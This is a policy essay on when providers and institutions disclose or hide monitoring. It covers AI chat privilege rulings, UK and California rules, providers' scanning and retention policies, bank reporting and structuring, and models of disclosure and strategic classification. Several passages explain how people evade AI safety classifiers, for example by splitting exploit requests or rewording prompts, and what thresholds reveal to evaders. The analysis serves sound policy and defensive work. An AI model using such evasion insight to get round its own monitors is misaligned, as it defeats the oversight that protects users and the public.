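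The result looks odd when compared with email. Email providers also scan messages and hand some over to the authorities, yet clients don't lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. New York has a statute to that effect, although federal law governed Heppner's case. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Their question is a good challenge to the reasoning about confidentiality but a weaker one to the outcome, because a translator carries a conversation between client and lawyer, while Heppner was talking to Claude alone.

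A federal court in Michigan reached a different result that winter in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case that AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs with Rakoff's ruling. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court protected her ChatGPT material as work product. It reasoned that a party normally loses this protection by disclosing material to an opponent, and that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because someone who represents herself needs no lawyer's direction and work product does not depend on confidentiality as privilege does. Neither ruling binds other courts.

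The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff left open how another provider's privacy policy might change the analysis. He also did not decide how it would apply to a tool that is not public. AI Law Wiki thinks business tools with confidentiality assurances may fare better, but Bloomberg Government expects Rakoff's reasoning to apply to some of them. Providers could help their users by writing narrower clauses. If a policy let staff read only flagged chats, and let the company give data to the authorities only under a legal order or in an emergency, the next defendant would have a better argument and evaders would learn no more than they do from a broad policy.

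### Duties to describe a monitor in Britain and California

If a service uses "proactive technology" to meet its duties on illegal content, section 10 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires its terms to give clear, accessible information about the technology, "including the kind of technology, when it is used, and how it works". The term covers tools that analyse content, profile users or identify behaviour. Under section 231, content analysis does not count if the provider uses it in response to a user's report.

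As Parliament enacted it, the duty does not cover most of what an AI company monitors. It applies to user-to-user services, which section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as those where one user may encounter another's content. A site where people share chatbot characters could fall within that definition, but a private conversation with a chatbot generally would not.

The Act does not specify how much detail "how it works" requires, and the regulator, Ofcom, has added little. Ofcom explains in *Annex 1*, which responds to comments on its first codes of practice, that the measures on terms of service restate the statutory duties and leave services flexibility.

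Ofcom's *Volume 4* (2026) explains its thinking more clearly, though the document contains proposals for the largest services and concerns different sections of the Act. Ofcom wants terms specific enough for users to judge whether a post is allowed. It also warns that detailed descriptions of detection thresholds, enforcement triggers or the deciding factors in borderline cases could help people evade moderation. It therefore proposes that a company's internal rules may be more precise than its published ones, for example by specifying thresholds, as long as they never justify an action that the published rules would not.

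Under Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U Code*, people whose posts a proactive tool has removed or made less visible can complain that the service used the tool in a way its terms do not cover. This is harder to show when the terms are vague, so services have a reason to keep them vague even when they have no evaders.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies only to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide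 Prevention how many crisis referrals it made, without identifying anyone. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

It is sensible to require detail about the crisis referral protocol. Someone who reads it and rewords a message to avoid a referral could come to harm, but most of the people it covers don't want to evade it, and parents and clinicians can check whether it is adequate. The number of referrals will be less informative than it looks, because a low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the detector missed most of them.

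### What providers publish

The table compares what four providers say about consumer or business chats. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries are based on their 2026 pages, and the Google and Microsoft entries on 2025 documentation.

| Service | Scanning | Human review | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Automated tools look for breaches of the rules | Trained staff assess flagged activity | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties |
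| Anthropic, Claude | Classifiers score conversations | Staff may read flagged chats | Deleted chats go within 30 days; flagged ones stay up to two years and scores up to seven |
| Google, Gemini | Automated tools help to maintain safety | Reviewers read some chats, and Google warns users not to enter confidential information | 18 months by default; three years for chats that people have reviewed |
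| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Classifiers and checks for patterns of abuse | Authorised employees may read flagged material | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring |

Microsoft lets approved Azure business customers switch off the storage and human review of their prompts, on the understanding that they take more responsibility for misuse. Consumers do not have this option. Microsoft can offer it to approved businesses because it knows who they are.

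A table like this makes the information look easier to find than it is. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, collected the documents that governed chat data at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see which policies a user would encounter. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. The researchers coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

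They found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. For Anthropic, this reflects a change announced that August. In nearly every case, subsidiary policies described practices that the main policy left out. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to subsidiary ones. The researchers found it hard to answer their own questions from these documents, and concluded that doing so might be practically impossible for consumers.

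The study is mostly about training, and the policies have changed since, so it is weak evidence of how well companies now describe safety monitoring. Its findings on retention are relevant to monitoring but need careful interpretation. According to the text, every company appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the accompanying table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Most likely, the table describes ordinary chats and the text includes the exceptions. If so, a user who checks the standard retention period will be misled about how long the company keeps a chat that a monitor has flagged.

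Disclosures about safety monitoring are even more scattered than the study could show. OpenAI described its referrals to police in a blog post, and Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard in a system card. King and colleagues thought consumers were highly unlikely to know to look at such cards.

### Whether an unread notice obtains consent

Few people read these documents. Ofcom reports that only 19% of UK internet users aged 16 and over said they had ever needed to look at a social media service's terms, and that some video services' terms take up to 64 minutes to read. Plainer writing helps those who do look. In one experiment that Ofcom cites, rewriting terms from a graduate's reading level to a 14-year-old's raised comprehension by 16.9% among adults with no more than school-leaving qualifications. Getting people to look is harder. Ofcom's own trials suggested that prompts alone are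 unlikely to have a dramatic effect, and it recommends reminders at relevant moments, such as when someone uploads a post.

In the ordinary sense, a person consents to something if she knows about it and could have refused. Courts often require only that the company gave adequate notice and the user accepted the terms, as the Ubisoft and Heppner rulings show. This rule is workable, since otherwise anyone could escape a contract by not reading it, but a user who accepts a policy unread has not made an informed choice.

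Better notices would tell users about monitoring but wouldn't let them refuse it. King and colleagues want companies to ask users to opt in before training on their chats, which would work because a company can train on the chats of those who agree. Safety monitoring can't be optional in this way, because people planning fraud would be the first to decline. Users who object can only go elsewhere, for example by running an open-weight model on their own computer, which takes some skill and usually means using a weaker model.

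So it is more accurate to call these notices warnings, though they still let people decide what to leave out of a chat. Providers should put one short sentence about human review next to the box where people type. Evaders can already find that fact on a help page, so the sentence would give them no new information.

Journalists, regulators and researchers do read the long documents, and can show when a company's practices differ from what it wrote. This provides some accountability even if no ordinary user opens the policy.

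### Hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket

Some monitoring works only if its targets don't know about it, and courts have occasionally accepted such secrecy. In 2009 the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona noticed that monthly stock losses had grown from about €8,000 in February to almost €25,000 in June. He installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones over the checkouts, and told the staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had recorded cashiers and other workers stealing goods or helping others to steal, and the company dismissed 14 people.

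Five of them took Spain to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the Spanish courts had failed to protect their private life. A chamber of the court agreed with them in 2018. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 14 votes to three in October 2019, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*.

The judges weighed whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring intruded, what reasons it had, whether a milder method would have worked, what it did with the results, and what safeguards the workers had. Lack of notice was not decisive, but it made the other factors more important, and only an overriding need to protect significant interests could justify giving no notice. The supermarket had such a need because it had suffered large losses and reasonably suspected serious theft by several people acting together. The "slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would not have been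 enough. The cameras covered an area open to the public, ran only until the thieves had been identified, and produced footage that few people saw. The court also accepted that telling any member of staff might have defeated the purpose of the monitoring.

The workers could have used legal remedies for the missing notice, including a complaint to Spain's data protection agency, but had not. The court counted the availability of these remedies in favour of the Spanish courts' decision. It accepted the covert monitoring partly because someone independent could examine it afterwards.

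The judgment concerns what states must do to protect employees, so it does not directly govern chatbot providers, but its conditions would still be a fair test of secret monitoring. A provider could meet them with an unannounced investigation of a few accounts it already suspects of extortion, if the investigation were limited to some weeks and open to later review. A hidden safeguard like the one Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 would have much more difficulty, because it would apply to every customer indefinitely and without any particular suspicion.

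## Banks: secret reports of suspicion and explained refusals

The Spanish supermarket chose to hide its cameras, and judges later considered whether its reasons were good enough. Banks have no such choice when they report a customer to the authorities on suspicion of money laundering, because the law forbids them to tell the customer. But when an American bank refuses the same customer a loan, the law requires it to explain why.

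### How a bank reports a customer

A suspicious activity report is a confidential account of transactions that may involve crime. American banks file these reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025, a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity or are designed to evade reporting rules. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose, or are unusual for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation.

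Suppose a florist who usually takes in $2,000 a week receives $40,000 from abroad and sends $35,000 of it to a stranger two days later. Her bank's software flags the payments, and an employee looks at the account. She may be laundering money, or a couple overseas may have paid her to arrange the flowers and venue for their wedding. The bank can ask her about the payments. If it remains suspicious, it files a report, which goes into a database that 464 agencies can access.

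Financial firms filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, including 2.8 million from banks and similar institutions. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are required when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A currency report implies no suspicion, and a bank is allowed to tell the customer about it.

Most of this system is public. Anyone can look up the thresholds, and FinCEN publishes advisories that list warning signs of particular crimes. The fact that a bank has reported this florist is secret. AI providers mostly do the reverse. For example, Anthropic tells a Fable 5 user that a classifier has diverted her request, but does not publish the score that triggers the diversion.

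### The ban on tipping off

Telling a customer about a report is known as tipping off. The American, British and European rules differ in how much they forbid.

| Rule | What a bank may not reveal | Does it apply only if an investigation is likely to suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| US: 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2) | That it has reported a transaction | No |
| UK: section 333A, Proceeds of Crime Act | That someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or planned | Yes |
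| EU: Article 73 of the 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation | That it has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, or is making a report | No |

The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* sets a maximum sentence of two years for tipping off. The EU regulation will apply to banks from July 2027. Its ban on tipping off is the broadest because it covers the bank's own assessment even if no report follows.

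In September 2026, American regulators explained why the reports are secret in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. If a customer learned of a report, they could frustrate an investigation, banks might become reluctant to report, and the people who file reports could be in danger. None of these reasons depends on keeping the detection method secret.

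A British case shows what worries investigators. In June 2018 the Serious Fraud Office phoned William Osmond, a London solicitor, about £4 million that a client had put towards a house in Mayfair. Osmond called the client the next day, flew to Malta within a week to see him, and worked out with him how to answer the investigators' questions. He also forged a letter. A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

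Osmond argued on appeal that the investigation was already public. The wider inquiry into a mining company was well known, but the Court of Appeal held in *R v William Osmond* (2026) that the client had not known investigators were looking at this particular purchase, and that Osmond had disclosed this. In the terms used for AI monitoring, the client already had existence disclosure and Osmond gave him an event notice. The court thought that telling a target is "inherently likely to prejudice the investigation", because the target may destroy evidence or flee. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any harm had resulted.

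### Structuring: how people evade a published threshold

When a reporting threshold is public, people can avoid a report by staying just below it. In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a casino in Reno with $100,000 in cash to pay towards a debt. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Splitting a large cash transaction to avoid a report is called structuring, and Ratzlaf did it as a direct result of being told the rule.

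Structuring is a crime in the United States even if the money was obtained legally. The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a person split the cash to avoid the report.

Banks also watch for structuring. They add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, so two deposits of $6,000 on the same day trigger a currency report. If the florist instead deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, she avoids that report, but the bank may file a secret suspicious activity report because the deposits look designed to evade the threshold. Structuring appeared in 1.25 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the total. The public threshold works partly because banks also run this less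 predictable check.

It is hard to measure how well the two checks work together. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency, the IRS (2026), reported that in nearly half the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a currency report of under $20,000. The median amounts in the currency reports it used were between $12,000 and $12,543. Evidently many people under investigation didn't stay below a limit they could have looked up. But the figures leave out anyone who split deposits without attracting attention, so they don't measure how many people evade the rule.

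The offence also affects people with nothing to hide. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly banked her takings in amounts below $10,000. She said her mother had told her that this saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and they dropped the case after newspapers reported it. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Hinders knew about the threshold but not that it was illegal to avoid it, and a fuller explanation of the rules would have protected her.

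In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that deposits near the threshold do not by themselves require a report. A bank has to report them only if it has some reason to suspect an attempt to evade, according to the answers reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. This should spare some people like Hinders, though a bank that fears a penalty may still report them.

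The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Firms filed about 167 million of these reports in ten years, and GAO calculated that they would have filed at least 90% fewer at the adjusted threshold. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (Office of Senator Kennedy, 2025). FinCEN's director told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials may act on the thresholds, though a pending rule proposal does not include a change (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

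A higher threshold would spare most lawful customers from being reported, but also let a launderer deposit larger sums without splitting them. Most of the currency reports that the IRS used would fall below a $30,000 threshold. Losing them would hurt investigators, although the IRS, which wants to keep the present threshold, has not shown how many of its cases depended on those reports.

### What secrecy costs customers and investigators

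If the florist's bank reports her by mistake, she cannot correct the report because she does not know about it. She would also struggle to sue, because Article 72 of the EU regulation protects a bank that reports in good faith from any liability, whether or not a crime took place. American law gives banks similar protection.

Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC after it delayed four of his transfers in 2006 and 2007 and would not tell him why. The bank had delayed them while it reported its suspicions to the British authorities. Shah claimed that the delays led Zimbabwe to seize his assets and that he had lost more than $300 million. The High Court ruled for HSBC in 2012. It found that the bank's staff had genuinely been suspicious, which was enough even if they were wrong, and that an unwritten term in his contract allowed the bank to withhold the information.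 Shah got a proper examination of the bank's conduct, but only after about five years of litigation that few customers could afford.

Banks receive little information about their mistakes either. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks how effective their reports are. In March 2025 the IRS announced a programme to give banks more feedback. Without feedback, a bank has a strong incentive to report too much, because it can be fined for failing to report suspicious transactions but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer in good faith. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, mostly on TD Bank, whose failures included not reporting suspicious transactions.

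When FinCEN (2025) released the October guidance, a Treasury under secretary acknowledged the problem, saying that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". The guidance also confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to report, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. This saves work but leaves less evidence for anyone who later compares the customers a bank reported with those it cleared.

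Official figures on how agencies use the reports are extensive but do not include an error rate. In fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people connected with bank filings. The Cato Institute (2026), which doubts the system's effectiveness, counts 28.7 million filings of all kinds in the same year. Dividing arrests by filings would be misleading, because most filings are routine currency reports, other agencies also make arrests, and a report may become useful years later.

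The IRS figures are somewhat more informative. In about 89% of the investigations the IRS opened, the main subject appeared in some filing, but a person can appear in one just for using a lot of cash. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so secret reports started roughly one IRS investigation in ten. That is a substantial contribution, but 4.8 million reports a year is a lot to file in secret when nobody can say how many were mistaken.

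### Accounts closed without reasons

A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer often closes the account. Many banks have refused to say why, partly for fear of tipping off the customer. The September 2026 statement was meant to correct this. FinCEN and the other regulators distinguish the secret report from the underlying facts, which are not secret. The florist's bank may discuss the dates, amounts and names on the two payments with her, and may tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud. She might guess that the bank has reported her, but the regulators accept that risk as long as the bank does not reveal the report itself.

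Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) observes that the regulators apparently regarded the confusion among banks as unnecessary. If so, customers had been going without explanations that the law already allowed. The statement permits explanations but creates no new duty to give them, so a bank can still say nothing.

Other American reforms deal more with why banks close accounts than with what they tell customers. An executive order of August 2025 called for fair access to banking. Rules completed in April and June 2026 bar three of the regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or solely because they run a lawful business that is politically unpopular. A customer who receives no reason will find it hard to tell whether her bank closed her account on one of these grounds anyway.

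Britain has gone further in requiring banks to explain account closures. In 2023 the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, a politician, who said the bank would not tell him why. He used his data protection rights to obtain the bank's file, which showed that staff had discussed his political views as well as commercial considerations. The government then promised customers stronger rights. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand it. Exceptions apply where the bank suspects serious crime or where an explanation would be unlawful, for example because it would tip the customer off.

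If banks explain every closure not covered by the exceptions, customers can infer from a missing explanation that the bank may have reported them. The EU regulation will create the same problem, because it lets customers ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions but not about a report. The American distinction between facts and reports avoids much of this problem, provided that a bank explains suspicious payments in the same way whether or not it has filed a report, so that customers cannot tell from the notice whether one exists.

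### The reasons for a refused loan

The rules are very different when the florist applies for a car loan. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, an American lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify her of a refusal. In this adverse-action notice, the lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot merely say that she failed to reach its minimum score.

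The lender does not have to disclose its scoring formula. It can choose which reasons to give by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, one method described in the regulation's official commentary. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and the florist scores 145.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
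| Card balances compared with credit limits | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Time in business | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Payment record | 90 | 85 | None |

In its notice, the lender would tell her that it refused the loan because of her card balances relative to their limits, the number of her recent applications and her time in business. It would not mention the 200, the 145 or the points for each factor. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. It also requires lenders to give the real reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see their relevance.

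She learns from the notice what to improve. She can pay down her card debt and stop applying for credit for a while. If the balance is wrong, she can have it corrected, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of the credit report the lender used and lets her dispute errors in it. Disputing errors is the main thing a customer named in a suspicious activity report cannot do.

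It also shows her what to fake, though faking is harder. She could borrow from her brother to clear her cards just before the card company reports the balance, then run them up again. She could lie about how long she has been in business, but the lender can ask for tax returns, and lying to get a loan is a crime. Some applicants have paid strangers to add them as authorised users of old credit cards, to appear to have a long and reliable history. FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, planned in 2007 to ignore such cards. The next year it instead changed its formula to reduce the benefit of bought histories while still counting genuine family members.

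Lenders can disclose this much about credit scoring because other people hold most of the evidence, so an applicant cannot simply edit her payment record. The changes that raise her score also often make her a safer borrower.

The duty to give reasons has so far remained in force despite deregulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, warned lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. In November 2025 the bureau proposed narrowing the regulation's protections against discrimination but did not propose changing the notice requirement.

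### How far the banking rules suit AI services

Secret reports are justified because a public authority receives them and may investigate, but most AI monitoring involves no such authority. When a classifier sends a penetration tester's exploit request to a weaker model, there is no outside investigation to protect. A provider might still stay silent to make probing harder, as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable 5. But it would be making its own decision about its own product, with no statute to limit its secrecy and no regulator to check how it is used.

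The banking rules are a closer fit for OpenAI's referrals to police. Someone planning an attack who learned of a referral could hide weapons or act sooner. He could not destroy his chats as easily as Osmond's client could have destroyed documents, because the provider has a copy. Temporary secrecy is reasonable, but it should end once the police no longer need it. The permanent American ban on revealing a report is a poor model because it leaves a wrongly reported person unable to object even after any investigation has closed.

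A provider could apply the banks' distinction between facts and reports right away by using the same wording in every ban notice, whether or not it had contacted the police. If it explained most bans but not those it had referred to the police, the missing explanation would tip people off.

Banks' rules on structuring carry over less completely to AI providers. An extortionist who splits an exploit into ten harmless-looking requests resembles a depositor who splits his cash. A provider can forbid this in its terms and look at requests together, but it cannot make it a crime. It also lacks a dependable way to add the requests up. Banks can total deposits because they check customers' identities and count in dollars. An extortionist can spread his requests over several accounts, and a provider has no simple sum that would reveal that ten programming questions amount to an attack.

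Adverse-action notices, which tell applicants why a lender denied them credit, are a better model for explaining account restrictions than for explaining refusals of single prompts. A florist who is denied credit needs months to build a better credit record, but an extortionist who learns why a classifier refused his prompt can reword it in seconds and see at once whether the new version works.

Providers could narrow that gap by asking for evidence that is harder to change than a prompt. OpenAI already directs some diverted Codex users to a programme for verified security professionals. If the provider told the tester that it could not confirm her permission to attack the server, she could send her contract with the server's owner, while the extortionist would have to forge one.

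## Models of when disclosure helps or harms a monitor

Models from law, economics and computer science can show precisely why an explanation that is safe for a bank to give may be risky for an AI provider. Their conclusions about secrecy differ, mostly because of different assumptions about how much people can learn about a monitor and how hard it is for them to respond.

### Attackers who can try again

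Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. To explain this difference, the law professor Peter Swire classified disclosures in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, for example by showing defenders a flaw to fix. This gives four cases, shown here with an example of each.

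| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a fact anyone can look up | Open source: the design of a widely used cipher |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the route of a troopship | Information sharing: a new flaw in software that many firms run |

Secrecy protects a defender less when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and tell each other what they learned, three conditions Swire had set out in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). In his example, a pit covered with leaves may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk round it. Attacks on computers usually meet all three conditions, since a hacker can send thousands of probes to a firewall with almost no effort, see whether one gets in, and post the result online.

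Swire made an exception for surveillance. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning anything about it, so secrecy remains effective against repeated attacks.

AI providers use both kinds of defence. A classifier that refuses an exploit request is a pit, because the extortionist can see that it stopped him. A classifier that lets the conversation continue and flags it for human review is more like a camera, at least until the provider bans the account. The second classifier should therefore stay secret for longer. With Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic tried to make a pit as hard to notice as a camera.

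Swire thought disclosure helps defenders most when many independent users need to fix a flaw and nobody can reach them privately or order them to act. An AI provider runs its monitor centrally, so it can fix a fault in one place, and it can hire outside testers without publishing anything. Publishing a classifier's details would therefore improve security less than publishing a cipher does, even though secrecy does little to protect a classifier that refuses requests. Accountability, which Swire treated as a separate benefit of openness, is the better reason to publish details that probing would soon reveal anyway.

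The model has no numbers, and the hardest thing to estimate is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack warned that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard, and offered surveillance as the one clear case. He had also found, in interviews with security experts, that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow somebody else's script and are stuck if one step fails. Publishing more can speed up the spread. According to *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure of a software flaw than after limited disclosure.

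A defender can also keep changing its defences. If a provider retrains its classifier every week, whatever an extortionist learned last week may no longer work. But Swire noted that changing defences also burdens authorised users. For example, a penetration tester's prompts may stop working after the classifier is retrained.

### Announcing where enforcement happens

Suppose the police can patrol only some of a city's roads. Drivers who speed face a small chance of a fine on every road if the police keep the locations secret, but a near-certain fine on the patrolled roads and none elsewhere if the police announce them. The economist Edward Lazear used this comparison in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) to ask whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover.

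Let q be the share of roads with a patrol, K the fine and g what a driver gains by speeding. When the locations are secret, a driver who cares only about the average outcome obeys the limit if

q × K > g

The same calculation applies to reviewing conversations. Suppose a provider reviews 5% of them at random, always recognises an offence when it reviews one, and imposes a penalty worth 100 to the offender. The expected penalty is 5. If users don't know which conversations the provider will review, the policy deters only those who would gain less than 5 from an offence. If the provider announces which 5% it will review, the policy deters offences only in those conversations.

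| Offender's gain | Reviewed part secret | Reviewed part announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Obeys everywhere | Obeys only in the reviewed 5% |
| 20 | Offends everywhere | Obeys only in the reviewed 5% |
| 150 | Offends everywhere | Offends everywhere |

Secrecy therefore works better against people with little to gain, and announcement works better against people with more to gain, as long as the penalty still exceeds the gain. Lazear similarly concluded that pupils who find learning very hard should know exactly what an exam will cover, because an exam that could cover anything gives them too little reason to study at all.

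Announcing what is monitored works less well for chatbots than for roads. A driver who slows down for an announced patrol makes that road safer, but an extortionist who learns that the provider reviews only morning conversations can ask in the afternoon. Announcement makes more sense when it covers the dangerous conversations themselves. A provider could say that it reviews every conversation about producing nerve agents, since someone who wants to produce one can't easily move to another subject.

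The provider in the example keeps secret which conversations it reviews, but for deterrence to work, users have to know that some review occurs and what the penalty is. If they believe the provider reviews nothing, they expect no penalty, and the 5% review rate deters no one. If they think the rate is 1%, only people with a gain below 1 will obey, and publishing the true rate would deter more. If they think it is 20%, publishing the true rate would weaken deterrence.

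The size of the penalty matters as much as the review rate. An account may be worth 100 to a penetration tester with years of saved work, but perhaps 2 to an extortionist who can open another in minutes. At a review rate of 5%, the extortionist's expected penalty is 0.1. Random review is therefore the weakest deterrent against the people the provider most wants to stop, unless the provider can also refer them to the police.

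A random sample is unusually well suited to secrecy because it has the advantages of a cipher's key. One advantage, according to *Security by Obscurity*, CITP's reply to Swire on a Princeton University blog, is that cryptographers can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A provider can likewise draw a new sample every day, and an extortionist who knows everything else about the system still faces a 5% chance of review.

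But random review finds very few offences. If one message in 10,000 breaks the rules, a 5% sample of a million messages contains 50,000 messages and about five offences. The other 49,995 messages belong to people who did nothing wrong and may not want a stranger to read them. Random review is easier to justify as a small supplement to classifiers than as the main monitor.

Concentrating reviews on certain days can deter people whom a constant rate would not. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that short periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. Suppose every offender gains 20. Reviewing 5% of conversations every day deters none of them. Reviewing 25% on one day in five takes the same effort and deters all of them on those days, provided users know which days they are. Again, this helps only if offenders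 can't wait for a day without reviews.

### A published classifier that allows for gaming

A classifier, unlike a random draw, flags people based on their observed features, which they can change. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked whether a classifier could work well even if everyone knew how it worked. They modelled this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then decides whether to change his features, at a known cost, to get a better result. Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

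In the basic version, Contestant receives 1 if the classifier accepts him and −1 if it rejects him. Acceptance therefore raises his payoff by 2, and he changes his features only if making the change subtracts less than 2 from it. Jury can predict this and choose a classifier that allows for it.

Their opening example is a school that knows pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school announces that it counts books, parents will buy some. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with more than 50 books do well and others do not. Books cost $10 each, and a place at the school is worth $200 to any parent, so nobody will buy 20 or more. The school should publish a cutoff of 70. A family with 55 books will buy 15 more to get in, but a family with 45 won't buy the 25 it needs, because they would cost $250. The school admits exactly the children who will do well,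 even though everyone knows the rule, but families with between 50 and 70 books have to buy more just to qualify.

The gap between 50 and 70 serves the same purpose as Anthropic's safety margin, and both burden honest people. In the school they buy books, and on a chatbot they either put up with false positives or do extra work to show that their requests are legitimate.

The method depends on changes being difficult to make. If books were free, every family would reach any cutoff, and the school would learn nothing from the count. A classifier that relies on a prompt's wording has the same problem, because rewording takes almost no effort. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on a more promising case, spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change his adjectives, but if he removes the link to his malware, the message loses its purpose. For a chatbot,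 the closest equivalent to that link is the model's answer. An extortionist can disguise his request as homework, but at some point the model has to write code that breaks into the server, and a classifier can examine that code.

In the spam experiment, the new algorithm was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the researchers had estimated its costs badly. They also proved that a good published classifier can be found efficiently for a broad family of cost functions, but that the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. They called secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions, but accepted that it might sometimes be necessary.

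### How secrecy can increase errors

Now suppose the school keeps its cutoff of 70 secret. Parents ask around, look at who got in, and conclude that it is 65. Families with 50 to 65 books buy enough to reach 65, and families with 65 to 70 think they are safe. The school rejects all of them, so an estimate only five books too low excludes every deserving family in a range of 20 books.

If parents guess 75 instead, the damage is smaller. A family with 52 books thinks it needs 23 more, decides $230 is too much and gives up, though it could have reached the real cutoff for $180. Families with more than 55 books still get in.

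*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as a classifier's error rate when people have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know it. A positive price means that secrecy makes the classifier less accurate. The paper proves that the price must be positive if the share of people whose result changes because of secrecy is more than twice the published classifier's error rate.

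Suppose the published classifier is wrong about 4% of people, and secrecy changes the result for 12%. Secrecy can correct the result for at most 4%, so at least 8% go from a correct result to a wrong one. The error rate therefore rises by at least four percentage points.

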